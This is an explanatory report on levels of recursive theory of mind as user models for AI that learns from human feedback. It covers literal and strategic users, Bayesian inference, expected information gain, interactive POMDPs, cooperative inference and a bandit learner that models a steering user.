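# Levels of recursive theory of mind as user models for AI that learns from human feedback

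## How an AI learns from human answers

Many AI systems learn what people want from the answers people give them. A shopping site learns from clicks, a household robot from demonstrations and corrections, and a chatbot from ratings of its replies. Any such system, called the learner, needs a user model, which is an assumption about how a person's answers depend on what that person wants, knows and believes. In the simplest user model, people report what they want, with some error. In other models, the user has beliefs about the learner and chooses answers with those beliefs in mind.

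*The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses the example of a car-shopping site that has to find the price that suits a visitor. Its designers know that some visitors want a cheap used car and others want a luxury car. The site shows two cars at a time, and the visitor chooses the more suitable one. Suppose a visitor wants to spend about €25,000 and is shown one car at €20,000 and another at €35,000. A visitor who is just reporting a preference picks the first, because it is closer to that price. But if the last several pairs were all old hatchbacks, the visitor may have concluded that the site has classed them as a bargain hunter. Picking the €35,000 car then also makes sense, as a way to get better cars on the next screen.

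Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, call the corresponding assumptions the passive and the active user model. Under the passive model, feedback depends only on the item on the screen. Under the active model, the user anticipates which item the system will show next and chooses feedback to steer it toward a good one. The site records only the click, so its designers have to decide in advance which model it will use to interpret that click.

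### The literal user

The visitor who picks the €20,000 car is a literal user: someone whose answers depend only on the question and on what they want. Let θ stand for what the user wants (on the car site, a price), x for the question, y for the answer and b for the user's beliefs about the learner. Keurulainen and colleagues define the literal user by the equation

P(y | x, θ, b) = P(y | x, θ)

The belief b does not appear on the right-hand side, so the visitor's opinion of the site does not affect the answers.

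Literal answers need not be flawless. People misclick, and they waver between options that are nearly as good as each other. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that the user is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, in its simplest form, as

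P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r(c) is the value of option c to the user, the sum runs over all the options on offer, and β measures how reliably the user picks the better ones. At β = 0 the user chooses at random; as β grows, the user almost always takes the best option. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to a logistic curve:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(B) − r(A))))

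For a given β, the probability of each answer depends only on the difference in value between the two options. With β = 1, the person chooses at random if the difference is zero, picks the better option 73% of the time if it is 1, and picks it 90% of the time if it is 2.2. On the car site, a car's value depends on how far its price is from θ, so the person's answer is almost random when two cars have almost the same price.

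Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming only that the user gets, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available option, and then taking the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumption. Another reason to use the formula is that a learner that assumes perfect choices will permanently rule out the user's true preferences the first time the user makes a mistake. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point formally, proving that the assumption of perfect choice is not robust to any error in the user model, whereas the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds.

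The Boltzmann model assumes that people's errors are random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly, and no value of β describes that well. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if the model cannot explain what people do even when researchers know their goals, a learner cannot recover the right goals from behaviour alone.

A cruder assumption is that the user errs at a fixed rate, however close the options are. Christiano and colleagues assumed this in 2017, in work that laid the groundwork for training today's chatbots on human ratings. They simulated human error by flipping 10% of the answers, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). A fixed rate makes the arithmetic easy, and the worked example below also uses 10%.

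### The literal learner

A literal learner takes every answer as coming from a literal user. It starts with a prior, P(θ), which gives a probability to each thing the user might want, and after each answer it applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | x, y) = P(y | x, θ) · P(θ) / P(y | x)

The learner multiplies the old probability of each θ by P(y | x, θ), the probability that a user with that θ would have given this answer, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The user model affects this calculation only through P(y | x, θ).

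Take a buyer who wants either a cheap car or a dear one, and whose answers match the truth 90% of the time. The site begins with even odds. The buyer picks the dear car. A buyer who wants a dear car gives that answer with probability 0.9, and a buyer who wants a cheap one gives it with probability 0.1, so the new probability of "dear" is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If the buyer picks the expensive car a second time, the probability rises to 0.988, provided that errors in the two answers are independent. If the buyer picks the cheap car instead, the two answers cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

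In realistic problems, θ has far too many possible values to compute this sum. Practitioners either approximate the sum or look for the single θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Reward models for chatbots are usually trained the second way. In that case θ is the weights of a neural network, and the user model is the logistic curve above, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model.

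### Choosing the next question

The learner can also choose what to ask, which is the subject of a branch of machine learning called active learning. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the benefit with 400 artificial data points from two classes. A classifier trained on 30 randomly selected labels reached 90% accuracy when it instead repeatedly chose the point it was least certain about, compared with 70% for random selection. On a real task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 81% with active selection and 73% with random selection. Settles calls the person who supplies the labels an "oracle", which is equivalent to the literal user.

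The case for asking is even stronger when an AI is learning what people want, because observing their behaviour often isn't enough to tell. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) points out that many different desires could explain the same behaviour. A direct question, such as whether the person prefers path A or path B, can distinguish between them. The paper describes this use of questions as badly neglected.

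Which question should come next? The standard criterion is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. Entropy measures the uncertainty. For a set of probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

in bits. Even odds between two possibilities amount to 1 bit, certainty to 0 bits, and odds of 90 to 10 to 0.47 bits. The expected information gain of a question x is then

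EIG(x) = H[P(θ)] − average over y of H[P(θ | x, y)]

Before the first question, the car site has 1 bit of uncertainty. Whichever car the buyer picks, the site's probabilities become 90/10, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The question therefore provides 0.53 bits of information.

Now suppose the site starts at 90/10 in favour of "cheap", perhaps because the buyer has already answered once. The same question provides much less information. With probability 0.82 the buyer picks the cheap car, which raises the site's probability for "cheap" to 0.988 and leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. With probability 0.18 the buyer picks the expensive one, which returns the site to even odds and a full bit of uncertainty, more than before the question. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.26 bits, down from 0.47, so the expected gain is 0.21 bits.

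There is a second way to write the same quantity, and it is often easier to compute:

EIG(x) = H[P(y | x)] − average over θ of H[P(y | x, θ)]

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is for the learner. The second is the noise, meaning how unpredictable the answer would remain for someone who already knew what the user wanted. For the 90/10 case this gives 0.68 − 0.47, again 0.21 bits. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) traces the criterion to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956 and illustrates it with a game of Twenty Questions in which the player already knows that the target is a man born in the twentieth century. "Born in Antarctica?" gives almost no information, because the answer is no for every candidate. "European?" gives 0.80 bits, because it splits the candidates about evenly and has a clear answer for each. Asking whether the man prefers thrash metal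 to death metal gives only 0.01 bits, because although the player cannot predict the answer, knowing who the man is would hardly help.

Subtracting the noise matters when a person has to answer the questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that has to learn how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. An older criterion, volume removal, leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would halve the range, but a person can't answer the question. They prove that a pair of identical options is an optimum under volume removal, whereas under expected information gain it is the worst possible question because it yields zero bits. In their simulations and in a study with a physical robot, users found the questions chosen by information gain easier to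 answer.

The same paper derives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The system assigns each question a penalty in bits for the user's time and patience, and stops once even the best remaining question would yield less information than its penalty. On the car site, a third question is worth only 0.03 bits after two answers that agree, so a site that sets the penalty for a click at 0.05 bits should not ask it.

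Language models do not reliably ask such questions unaided. Choudhury and colleagues found that even strong models of the time kept proposing hypotheses that earlier answers had already excluded. Their method prompts the model for hypotheses, discards those that conflict with the answers so far, and then scores candidate questions by expected information gain. It raised success at Twenty Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting, and it also improved film recommendations. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) still describes suboptimal questioning in newer models, and trains language models to imitate a Bayesian agent that maximises expected information gain. The skill did not carry over to tasks outside the training set.

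### Kinds of feedback

Choosing between two options is only one way a user can give feedback. Jeon and colleagues show that many other kinds of feedback also fit the Boltzmann formula once the designer specifies the options the user was choosing among and the learner behaviour that each option stands for.

| Feedback | What the user chooses among | How a literal learner reads the choice |
|---|---|---|
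| Comparison | The options on show | The chosen one is probably better |
| Demonstration | Every course of action the user could have shown | This one is probably close to the best |
| Correction | Every push the user could have given the robot | The path after this push is probably better than after other pushes |
| Yes/no rating | "Yes" and "no" | "Yes" means the behaviour probably beat what the user expected |
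| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping was probably better than carrying on |

The learner shows the user the options only in a comparison. With a demonstration, the designer has to guess what else the user might have done, and a wrong guess distorts the inference. But a demonstration can carry more information. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. A demonstration gives the robot evidence about both the rug and the goal, while a comparison of two paths that both end at the goal gives it evidence only about the rug.

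The best kind of feedback seems to depend on the task. Metz and colleagues trained agents in ten simulated environments on six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and scores for general features of a situation. The feature scores worked best overall, but demonstrations worked best in one swimming task. The range used in practice is much narrower. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe that pairwise comparison is so dominant in training language models that many people treat "human feedback" and "human preferences" as synonyms.

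### Theory of mind and orders of belief

The visitor who clicks on the €35,000 car to change what the site shows is attributing beliefs to the site and reasoning about them, which the literal user never does. Psychologists call the capacity to ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind, a term from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on chimpanzees. In a well-known test, children hear a story in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who say that Sally will look in the basket can keep her belief apart from the facts.

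A first-order belief is about a fact, such as which price the visitor wants. A second-order belief is about someone else's belief, such as the visitor's belief that the site considers them a bargain hunter. A learner's belief is a probability distribution over θ, so the visitor's second-order belief is a distribution over the distributions the site might hold.

Psychologists number these levels one lower than we do here. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) define theory of mind as the ability to infer another's beliefs from their actions, and second-order theory of mind as the ability to infer someone's beliefs about another's beliefs. The visitor therefore needs only first-order theory of mind to hold a second-order belief about the site. A site that tracks what the visitor thinks the site believes needs second-order theory of mind.

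The literal user needs neither. The literal learner has a belief about what the user wants, but does not model the user as having beliefs about the learner. Keurulainen and colleagues place the literal user at level 1 and the literal learner at level 2, with higher levels for users and learners that model each other more deeply.

### Why the user model matters

The same answer means different things under different user models. When the visitor picks €35,000 over €20,000, a literal learner shifts its estimate towards prices above the midpoint, €27,500, and so away from the true €25,000. A learner that allowed for steering could read the click as a request for something more expensive than the hatchbacks. In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot watches a person walk along the pavement beside a lawn and has to infer whether walking on the grass is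 allowed. A literal walker uses grass and pavement equally often when both are allowed, so a robot that starts from even odds should put the probability that the grass is forbidden at two thirds. A walker who wants to teach the robot would always cross the grass if that were allowed, so a robot that assumes such a walker becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. If the walker was in fact literal and just happened to take the pavement, the robot is now certain of something that may be false.

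How much a wrong user model harms inference depends on how wrong it is. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions about how people really behave, the error in what the learner infers grows at most in proportion to the error in the user model. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), however, treating every user as Boltzmann-rational hurt inference far more than the users' irrationality did when the learner knew what form it took. For example, short-sighted users headed for a nearby reward because they could not see a larger one further off, and the learner concluded that they did not want the larger one. Confusing a steering user with a literal one can be a similarly large error, since the two may want the same car but click on opposite ones. This could plausibly happen, because people change their demonstrations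 when they know that someone will learn from them.

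## Setting out the levels

Someone who changes a demonstration because a learner is watching has a model of that learner. The learner may also have a model of this person, including the person's model of the learner, and the nesting can continue. Researchers in several fields have numbered these levels in different ways. This report uses the numbering from Keurulainen and colleagues, who give users odd levels and learners even ones. From level 2 upwards, each party has a model of a partner one level below.

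### The six levels

*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) uses a notation that shows the nesting. U is the user, S is the system, a prime marks a model of either, and brackets enclose what the party before them models. So S(U′) is a system with a model of its user, and U(S′(U″)) is a user with a model of such a system. The level equals the number of letters.

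Level 1 is the literal user, U, and level 2 is the literal learner, S(U′). This learner can choose informative questions, but it uses them only to get answers.

The strategic user at level 3, U(S′(U″)), has a second-order belief, which allows two new kinds of behaviour. The user can draw conclusions from the questions, as the visitor to the car site does from the run of old hatchbacks. The user can also choose answers for their effect on the learner. Keurulainen and colleagues assume that the user wants to teach, so this user prefers the answer that will lead the learner to assign the highest probability to the true θ. That answer may differ from the literal one, as with the click on the €35,000 car.

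The pragmatic learner at level 4, S(U′(S″(U‴))), models this strategic user. It can therefore interpret the click as a request for better cars. It also expects the visitor to draw conclusions from the pairs on the screen, so it can choose a pair that reveals its own estimate. A level 5 user knows that the learner may be doing this and can consider whether a question is meant to get information or to give it. A level 6 learner anticipates this too, and might ask something with an obvious answer so that the user recognises the question as rhetorical. Keurulainen and colleagues simulated only the level 3 user, and proposed levels 4 to 6 without implementing them.

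### Other numbering schemes

Milli and Dragan number users and learners separately, as H₀, H₁, H₂ and R₀, R₁, R₂ (for human and robot). H₀ is the literal user, and two rules generate the rest:

R_k = BR(H_k)

H_{k+1} = IR(R_k)

The learner R_k is a best response (BR) to the user H_k, meaning that no other learner would earn a higher joint payoff with H_k. The payoff might be the accuracy of what the learner infers. The user H_{k+1} is an improving response (IR) to R_k, meaning that H_{k+1} does at least as well with R_k as H_k did, but not necessarily as well as possible. Milli and Dragan chose this weaker condition for users because people are not perfectly rational. H_k is at level 2k + 1 and R_k is at level 2k + 2.

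From the two definitions it follows directly that

U(H_k, R_k) ≤ U(H_{k+1}, R_k) ≤ U(H_{k+1}, R_{k+1})

where U is the joint payoff. The first inequality holds because the user improves, the second because the learner then responds as well as it can. So two partners who climb together never lose by it, whatever the task, as long as each step starts from a correct model of the other. How much they gain is another matter, and the gain can be zero.

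Çelikok and colleagues assign levels only to the learner's assumption about the user. At L1, the designers prescribe a user model that the system does not adapt. At L2, as in most recommendation systems, the system learns a profile of a user who merely reacts to what is on the screen. At L3, the user plans, but deals with a system that stays the same. At L4, the user plans and knows that the system adapts.

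Callaghan and colleagues number their levels by order of theory of mind (ToM). Their ToM-0 learner has beliefs about what it is learning but none about anyone's mind. A ToM-1 learner also has beliefs about what the user believes, and a ToM-2 learner adds beliefs about what the user thinks the learner believes.

Game theorists have a similar hierarchy for players who must guess what others will do. *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"* lists such level-k models, beginning with work by Nagel and by Stahl and Wilson in 1995. A step 0 player acts without thinking about the others, and a player at each higher step gives the best response to players one step below. Suppose many people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Step 0 players pick at random and average 50, so a step 1 player picks 33 and a step 2 player picks 22.

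In a level-k model, everyone believes that all the others are exactly one step behind. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) instead assume that a step k player expects a mixture of players from step 0 to step k − 1. *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, which presents an earlier version of the model, derives a Poisson distribution for the mixture from the idea that working memory makes each further step harder. The distribution's only free parameter is its mean. With a mean of 1.5 steps, which fits data from many games, there are 1.5 times as many step 1 players as step 0 players, so a step 2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Their picks would average 40, so the step 2 player picks 27, where the level-k player picked 22.

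The table shows which labels correspond.

| Level | Who | Milli and Dragan | Çelikok and colleagues (user model) | Callaghan and colleagues | Level-k step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Literal user | H₀ | L2 | none | 0 |
| 2 | Literal learner | R₀ | assumes L2 | ToM-0 | 1 |
| 3 | Strategic user | H₁ | L4 | ToM-1 | 2 |
| 4 | Pragmatic learner | R₁ | assumes L4 | ToM-2 | 3 |
| 5 | User who models a pragmatic learner | H₂ | L4 | none | 4 |
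| 6 | Learner who models a level 5 user | R₂ | assumes L4 | none | 5 |

### Where the schemes do not line up

Two of Çelikok's user models are missing from the table. L1 is missing because a system that never adapts its user model learns nothing from the answers, so it isn't a learner in the sense of the other schemes. L3 is missing because its user doesn't answer literally but has no second-order beliefs either. For example, a caller to a company's telephone menu may press the key for cancelling a contract because that is the quickest way to reach a human being. The caller doesn't want to cancel, so the answer isn't literal, but the menu forms no beliefs for the caller to have beliefs about. In the bracket notation this caller is U(S′), a user with an even number of letters, and the six levels don't include such users. Çelikok and colleagues also put the usual methods of learning from demonstrations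 in L3, since a demonstrator plans a route through a world that stays the same. Under the definitions of Keurulainen and colleagues, such a demonstrator is a literal user.

L4 in turn covers more than one level. It includes every user who plans with an adaptive system in mind, so a level 5 user falls under L4 as well.

The ToM labels skip ToM-1, which one might expect between levels 2 and 4. Callaghan and colleagues tested their learners on a task where a person teaches a rule for sorting cards into two bins, for example red in the first and blue in the second. A ToM-1 learner would also have beliefs about which rule the teacher has in mind. But the teacher knows the rule, so these beliefs would only duplicate the learner's beliefs about the rule itself. The learner would behave exactly like a ToM-0 learner, and Callaghan and colleagues left it out of their experiments. A ToM-1 learner would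 be useful if teachers could be wrong about what they are teaching, or if a visitor to the car site hadn't yet decided on a price.

The correspondence with level-k steps is the loosest. In the standard models, a step 0 player chooses at random, whereas a literal user's answers depend on what the user wants. If they didn't, no learner at any level could learn from them. Level-k players also give the best response every time, while Keurulainen and colleagues model users as Boltzmann-rational at every level. The cognitive hierarchy's idea of a mixture does carry over, because a learner can assume that some users are literal and others strategic.

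### Interactive POMDPs

The schemes so far specify who models whom, but a designer also needs to specify what a model contains and how it changes over a long exchange. The general formalism for this builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes one agent acting in a world it cannot fully observe. A POMDP includes the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and the observations it can make. Three functions give the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and the reward. The agent keeps a probability distribution over states, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and chooses actions for their expected reward over time. The literal learner is such an agent, with θ as the hidden state, questions as actions and answers as observations.

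Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend this to an agent i that deals with another agent j. They define an interactive POMDP as

⟨IS_i, A, T_i, Ω_i, O_i, R_i⟩, with IS_i = S × M_j

Here A contains the joint actions of both agents, T_i gives the transition probabilities, Ω_i the possible observations, O_i their probabilities and R_i the reward. The new element is IS_i, the set of interactive states, each of which combines a state of the world from S with a model of the other agent, j, from M_j. This model can be a simple rule, such as that j acts at random. It can also treat j as a rational agent with beliefs and preferences, and those beliefs may be about models of i.

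After each observation, agent i has more to do than in an ordinary POMDP. It predicts what j probably did under each model of j and uses that to work out how the world has changed. Then it works out what j probably observed and how j's beliefs changed as a result. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can see or alter the other's model directly. An agent can change the other's beliefs only through actions the other will observe, which is also how a strategic user influences a learner.

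Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the benefit of explicitly modeling another agent with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. An agent can listen for growls, which correctly indicate the tiger's door 85% of the time, or open a door, after which the tiger's position changes at random. A second agent plays at the same doors. Without a model of the second agent, the first has to treat its actions as noise, as if doors sometimes opened by themselves, so old growls become less useful as evidence. With an explicit model, it can predict when the other will open a door, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that the resulting plans are at least as good and usually better.

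Building the nesting from the bottom keeps it finite. A level 0 agent has beliefs only about the world. A level 1 agent also has beliefs about level 0 models of the other agent, and so on. Callaghan's ToM orders are the same levels. If each level contains at most M models, then solving an interactive POMDP of level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 at level 2 and 10,000 at level 4, and even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. With infinite nesting, an agent can only approach the exact solution. No finite level can be optimal against every partner, because an agent at level l may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply.

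*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) replaces the full distributions with samples at each level of nesting. Updating beliefs then takes less computation, but the agent still has to compare just as many plans. Callaghan and colleagues avoid the planning altogether. Their learner uses the interactive POMDP only to track what the teacher thinks the learner believes, and chooses its feedback by a simpler rule.

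Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, proposed the formalism for robots that learn from a human teacher. What the robot has to learn is part of the hidden state, the teacher is the other agent, and the teacher's actions, from words to gestures, are observations. They expected useful behaviour to follow without anyone programming it in. A robot that infers that its teacher has misjudged what it knows might interrupt to say what it understands and what it is unsure about. It might also glance at the teacher now and then, so that the teacher doesn't stop to check whether it is paying attention. These were predictions. They reported no experiment with nested models, and they listed how deep the nesting should go as an open question.

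### The grass example, level by level

Milli and Dragan's lawn story is a smaller example of what extra depth can bring. The learner starts out considering it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. A literal user takes the pavement half the time if it is allowed and always if it is forbidden.

Going up one level was enough to make the learner certain in that example, because a user who wanted to teach always crossed the grass when that was allowed. Milli and Dragan's general equations describe a less exact user, who picks each path with probability proportional to how strongly the previous learner would believe the truth after seeing it. With this user, the learner takes much longer to become certain.

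Let q be the probability that a user who may use the grass takes the pavement anyway. A learner that knows q and sees someone on the pavement applies Bayes' rule:

P(forbidden | pavement) = 1 / (1 + q)

That leaves a probability of q / (1 + q) for "allowed". If it sees someone on the grass, it is certain that the grass is allowed.

Now take the next user up, who may use the grass and wants the learner to know it. Walking on the grass would give the learner a belief of 1 in the truth, and walking on the pavement would give it q / (1 + q). Choosing in proportion to these two numbers, this user takes the pavement with probability

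q′ = [q / (1 + q)] / [1 + q / (1 + q)] = q / (1 + 2q)

The reciprocal is simpler: 1/q′ = 1/q + 2. Each rung of the ladder adds 2 to 1/q, which starts at 2 for the literal user. At rung k, counting from 0, the probability is therefore

q_k = 1 / (2k + 2)

A user who may not use the grass takes the pavement at every rung, because the grass would give the learner no belief in the truth at all. Putting q_k into Bayes' rule gives the belief of the matching learner:

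P(forbidden | pavement) = (2k + 2) / (2k + 3)

| Rung k | Levels of user and learner | User who may use the grass takes the pavement | Learner's belief in "forbidden" after seeing the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 (67%) |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 1/4 | 4/5 (80%) |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | 1/6 | 6/7 (86%) |
| 3 | 7 and 8 | 1/8 | 8/9 (89%) |

The first step up adds 13 percentage points to the learner's belief, the second 6 and the third 3. The learner's confidence is justified only if the user is at the rung it assumes. A learner that allows for a mixture of rungs, as in a cognitive hierarchy, reaches a belief between those it would hold for each rung alone. If it thinks that half of all users are at rung 0 and half at rung 1, it expects a user who is allowed to use the grass to take the pavement three times in eight, and its belief in "forbidden" is 8/11, or 73%.

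Communication as a whole also improves in the same way, as measured by the probability that the learner gives to the truth, averaged over both rules and both paths. This average is 2/3 with a literal user and a literal learner. It rises to 3/4 if only the user moves up, to level 3, then to 4/5 if the learner follows to level 4, and to 5/6 with a level 5 user. As long as the partner at the higher level models the other correctly, the average is n / (n + 1), where n is the higher of the two levels, and the remaining doubt is 1 / (n + 1). Going from level 2 to level 4 reduces the doubt from 33% to 20%, which may well be worth the effort, but reducing it to 1% would take level 99.

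The numbers also depend on how the user turns beliefs into choices, which can matter more than the level. Milli and Dragan note that researchers usually make the probability of a user's choice proportional to the exponential of the learner's belief, which is the Boltzmann formula again. If the belief is multiplied by a constant of 1 in the exponent, a level 3 user who cares only about teaching would walk on forbidden grass a third of the time. The matching learner's belief in "forbidden" after seeing the user take the pavement would be 66%, no better than the literal learner's. With a constant of 5, that belief would be 97%, higher than the proportional rule reaches by level 10. So a designer who models strategic users still has to find out how consistently they choose the better path.

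### Recursion without limit

As k grows, q_k falls towards zero. In the limit, anyone who may walk on the grass does so, and a person on the pavement tells the learner for certain that the grass is forbidden. Going up another level then changes nothing, because the user's choices and the learner's interpretation already fit each other. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, call this cooperative inference and define it by two equations that must hold at the same time:

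P_L(θ | y) ∝ P_U(y | θ) · P(θ)

P_U(y | θ) ∝ P_L(θ | y) · P(y)

P_L is the learner's belief about θ after the answer y, and P_U is the probability that the user gives that answer. P(θ) is the learner's prior, and P(y) is the user's initial tendency to give each answer. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

When both P(θ) and P(y) are uniform, we can solve these equations with a table that has a row for each path and a column for each rule, with 1 where the rule permits the path and 0 where it doesn't. Dividing each column by its sum gives the literal user's probabilities. Dividing each row of the result by its sum then gives the literal learner's beliefs. Another round of both gives levels 3 and 4, and so on. This procedure is called Sinkhorn iteration. Yang and colleagues use the same table as in the grass example but begin with the rows, so their learner starts with even odds between the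 rules when it sees the pavement path. They get the same fractions, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with the roles of user and learner exchanged.

*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proves that the procedure converges for every such table, whatever its size, as long as no row or column is all zeros. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) extends the solution to arbitrary priors. It also shows that cooperative inference is a special case of entropic optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another at low transport cost while keeping the plan spread out.

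Convergence does not guarantee certainty. Yang and colleagues prove that, for tables with as many answers as possible values of θ, unlimited recursion leads to perfect communication if and only if there is just one way to pair every answer with a different θ that could have produced it. In the grass example, only "forbidden" can go with the pavement, because the grass has to go with "allowed". The same reasoning works for longer chains. Suppose a teacher has to convey one of three thresholds by showing one of three sets of examples. The first set fits only threshold 1, the second fits 1 and 2, and the third fits all three. If the teacher always picks the best set for a literal learner, the learner's belief in the true threshold averages 61%. With unlimited recursion it reaches 100%, because the learner concludes that a teacher conveying threshold 2 would have shown the second set, and so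 takes the third set to mean threshold 3.

Real answers seldom rule anything out completely, which changes the limit. Suppose that a literal user walks on forbidden grass 10% of the time by mistake. All four entries in the table are now positive, so there are two possible pairings and, by the theorem, the learner cannot become certain. Wang and colleagues show that the limit depends only on the table's cross ratios. In a two-by-two table, the cross ratio is the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other, here (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1) = 9. Neither rescaling changes it. In the limit both rows and both columns add up to 1, so the learner's belief in "forbidden" after seeing the pavement must be a number a with a² / (1 − a)² = 9, which gives 75%. The literal learner was already at 64% and the learner at rung 1 is at 73%, so most of the possible gain comes from the first step.

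Even if the user makes a mistake only 1% of the time, the limit is no higher than 91%. A Boltzmann-rational user has some chance of choosing any option, so most of the user models that designers build are limited in this way, and a learner that uses one cannot become certain from a single answer at any depth of recursion.

In some cases, recursion also doesn't help at all. Suppose there are three paths and three possible rules, each rule permits two of the paths, and each path is legal under two of the rules. A literal learner that sees someone take a path gives even odds to the two rules that permit it. Both permitted paths would leave the learner equally unsure, so a user who wants to teach chooses between them at random, just like the literal user. The probabilities therefore stay the same at every level. The user and learner could communicate perfectly if they agreed beforehand which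 path stands for which rule, but they can't reach that agreement just by reasoning about each other.

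## Modelling a user who steers the AI

In the lawn example, the user gives only one answer. Most systems ask many questions, and each answer affects what comes next, so a user who steers has to plan ahead. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018; final version presented at NeurIPS 2019), Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues modelled such a user and tested the model on simulated users and on people.

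### The learner

The learner is a multi-armed bandit, a type of algorithm named after slot machines. It repeatedly picks one of several options, observes whether it gets a reward, and tries to collect as many rewards as it can. In the main experiments, the options are words. The user has a target word in mind, the learner asks whether one word at a time is relevant to it, and each "yes" counts as a reward.

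Every word has a list of numerical features, x, and θ is a list of weights that describes what the user is looking for. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the word's score, θ·x. A literal user says yes with probability

P(yes | x, θ) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Similar words have similar features, so an answer about "violin" also changes the learner's estimate for "cello". After each answer, the learner updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule. It then draws one θ at random from those beliefs and asks about the word that would score highest if that θ were right. This rule, called Thompson sampling, does not maximise expected information gain, because a bandit learner's rewards come from the words it shows. As *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) points out, a bandit can do well without learning θ exactly.

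### The user's plan

From the user's side, the learner is the environment, so Peltola and colleagues describe the user's problem as a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP with nothing hidden. The state is the history h, which contains every word and answer so far, including the word now on the screen. The actions are "yes" and "no". After each answer, the bandit updates its beliefs with it and picks the next word. The user can predict the update exactly, but Thompson sampling is random, so the user can only work out probabilities for the next word. The reward is the next word's score, and the horizon T is how many words ahead the user plans.

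Solving this process gives Q(h, y; θ), the total score the user can expect after giving the answer y and answering as well as possible from then on. The user then follows the Boltzmann formula, with Q as the value of each answer:

P(y | h, θ) = exp(β·Q(h, y; θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(h, y′; θ))

A planning user sometimes gives an answer that a literal user would almost never give. In one of the paper's examples, ten items are in a row, with a cluster of relevant items on the left and a better cluster on the right. The learner first asks about the sixth item, which lies between the clusters and has a relevance of only 6%. A literal user says no, but a user who plans one step ahead says yes because that makes the learner more likely to try an item near the better cluster.

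When planning, the user models the bandit as a literal learner. The real learner models this user, so it is at level 4, but it does only half of what that level allows. It infers the user's intent from their answers, but it chooses its questions by ordinary Thompson sampling, not to convey what it believes.

The model also assumes that the user knows the bandit's algorithm and remembers the whole history, and therefore knows exactly what a literal bandit would believe at each point. This assumption is demanding for a person, but it means the model needs much less computation than a general interactive POMDP, which would need a probability distribution over those beliefs. Since the real learner is not literal, the user's predictions about the next word will be somewhat wrong. The learner can allow for this because it can work out what the user predicted.

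### Working back from answers to goals

A planning user chooses answers to reach a goal, rather than just to label the item on the screen as a literal user does, so the learner has to infer that goal from the answers. This is a problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would explain observed actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that maximize a known reward. For example, a robot might watch a driver and infer how much the driver cares about speed and how much about safety. Here the actions are the user's answers, and the unknown reward is θ·x.

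The learner's task is easier than the robot's in one respect. The user's environment is a literal version of the learner, so the learner can simulate it, whereas the robot may not know how the car responds to the driver. But Q depends on θ, so in general the learner has to solve the user's planning problem again for every θ it considers.

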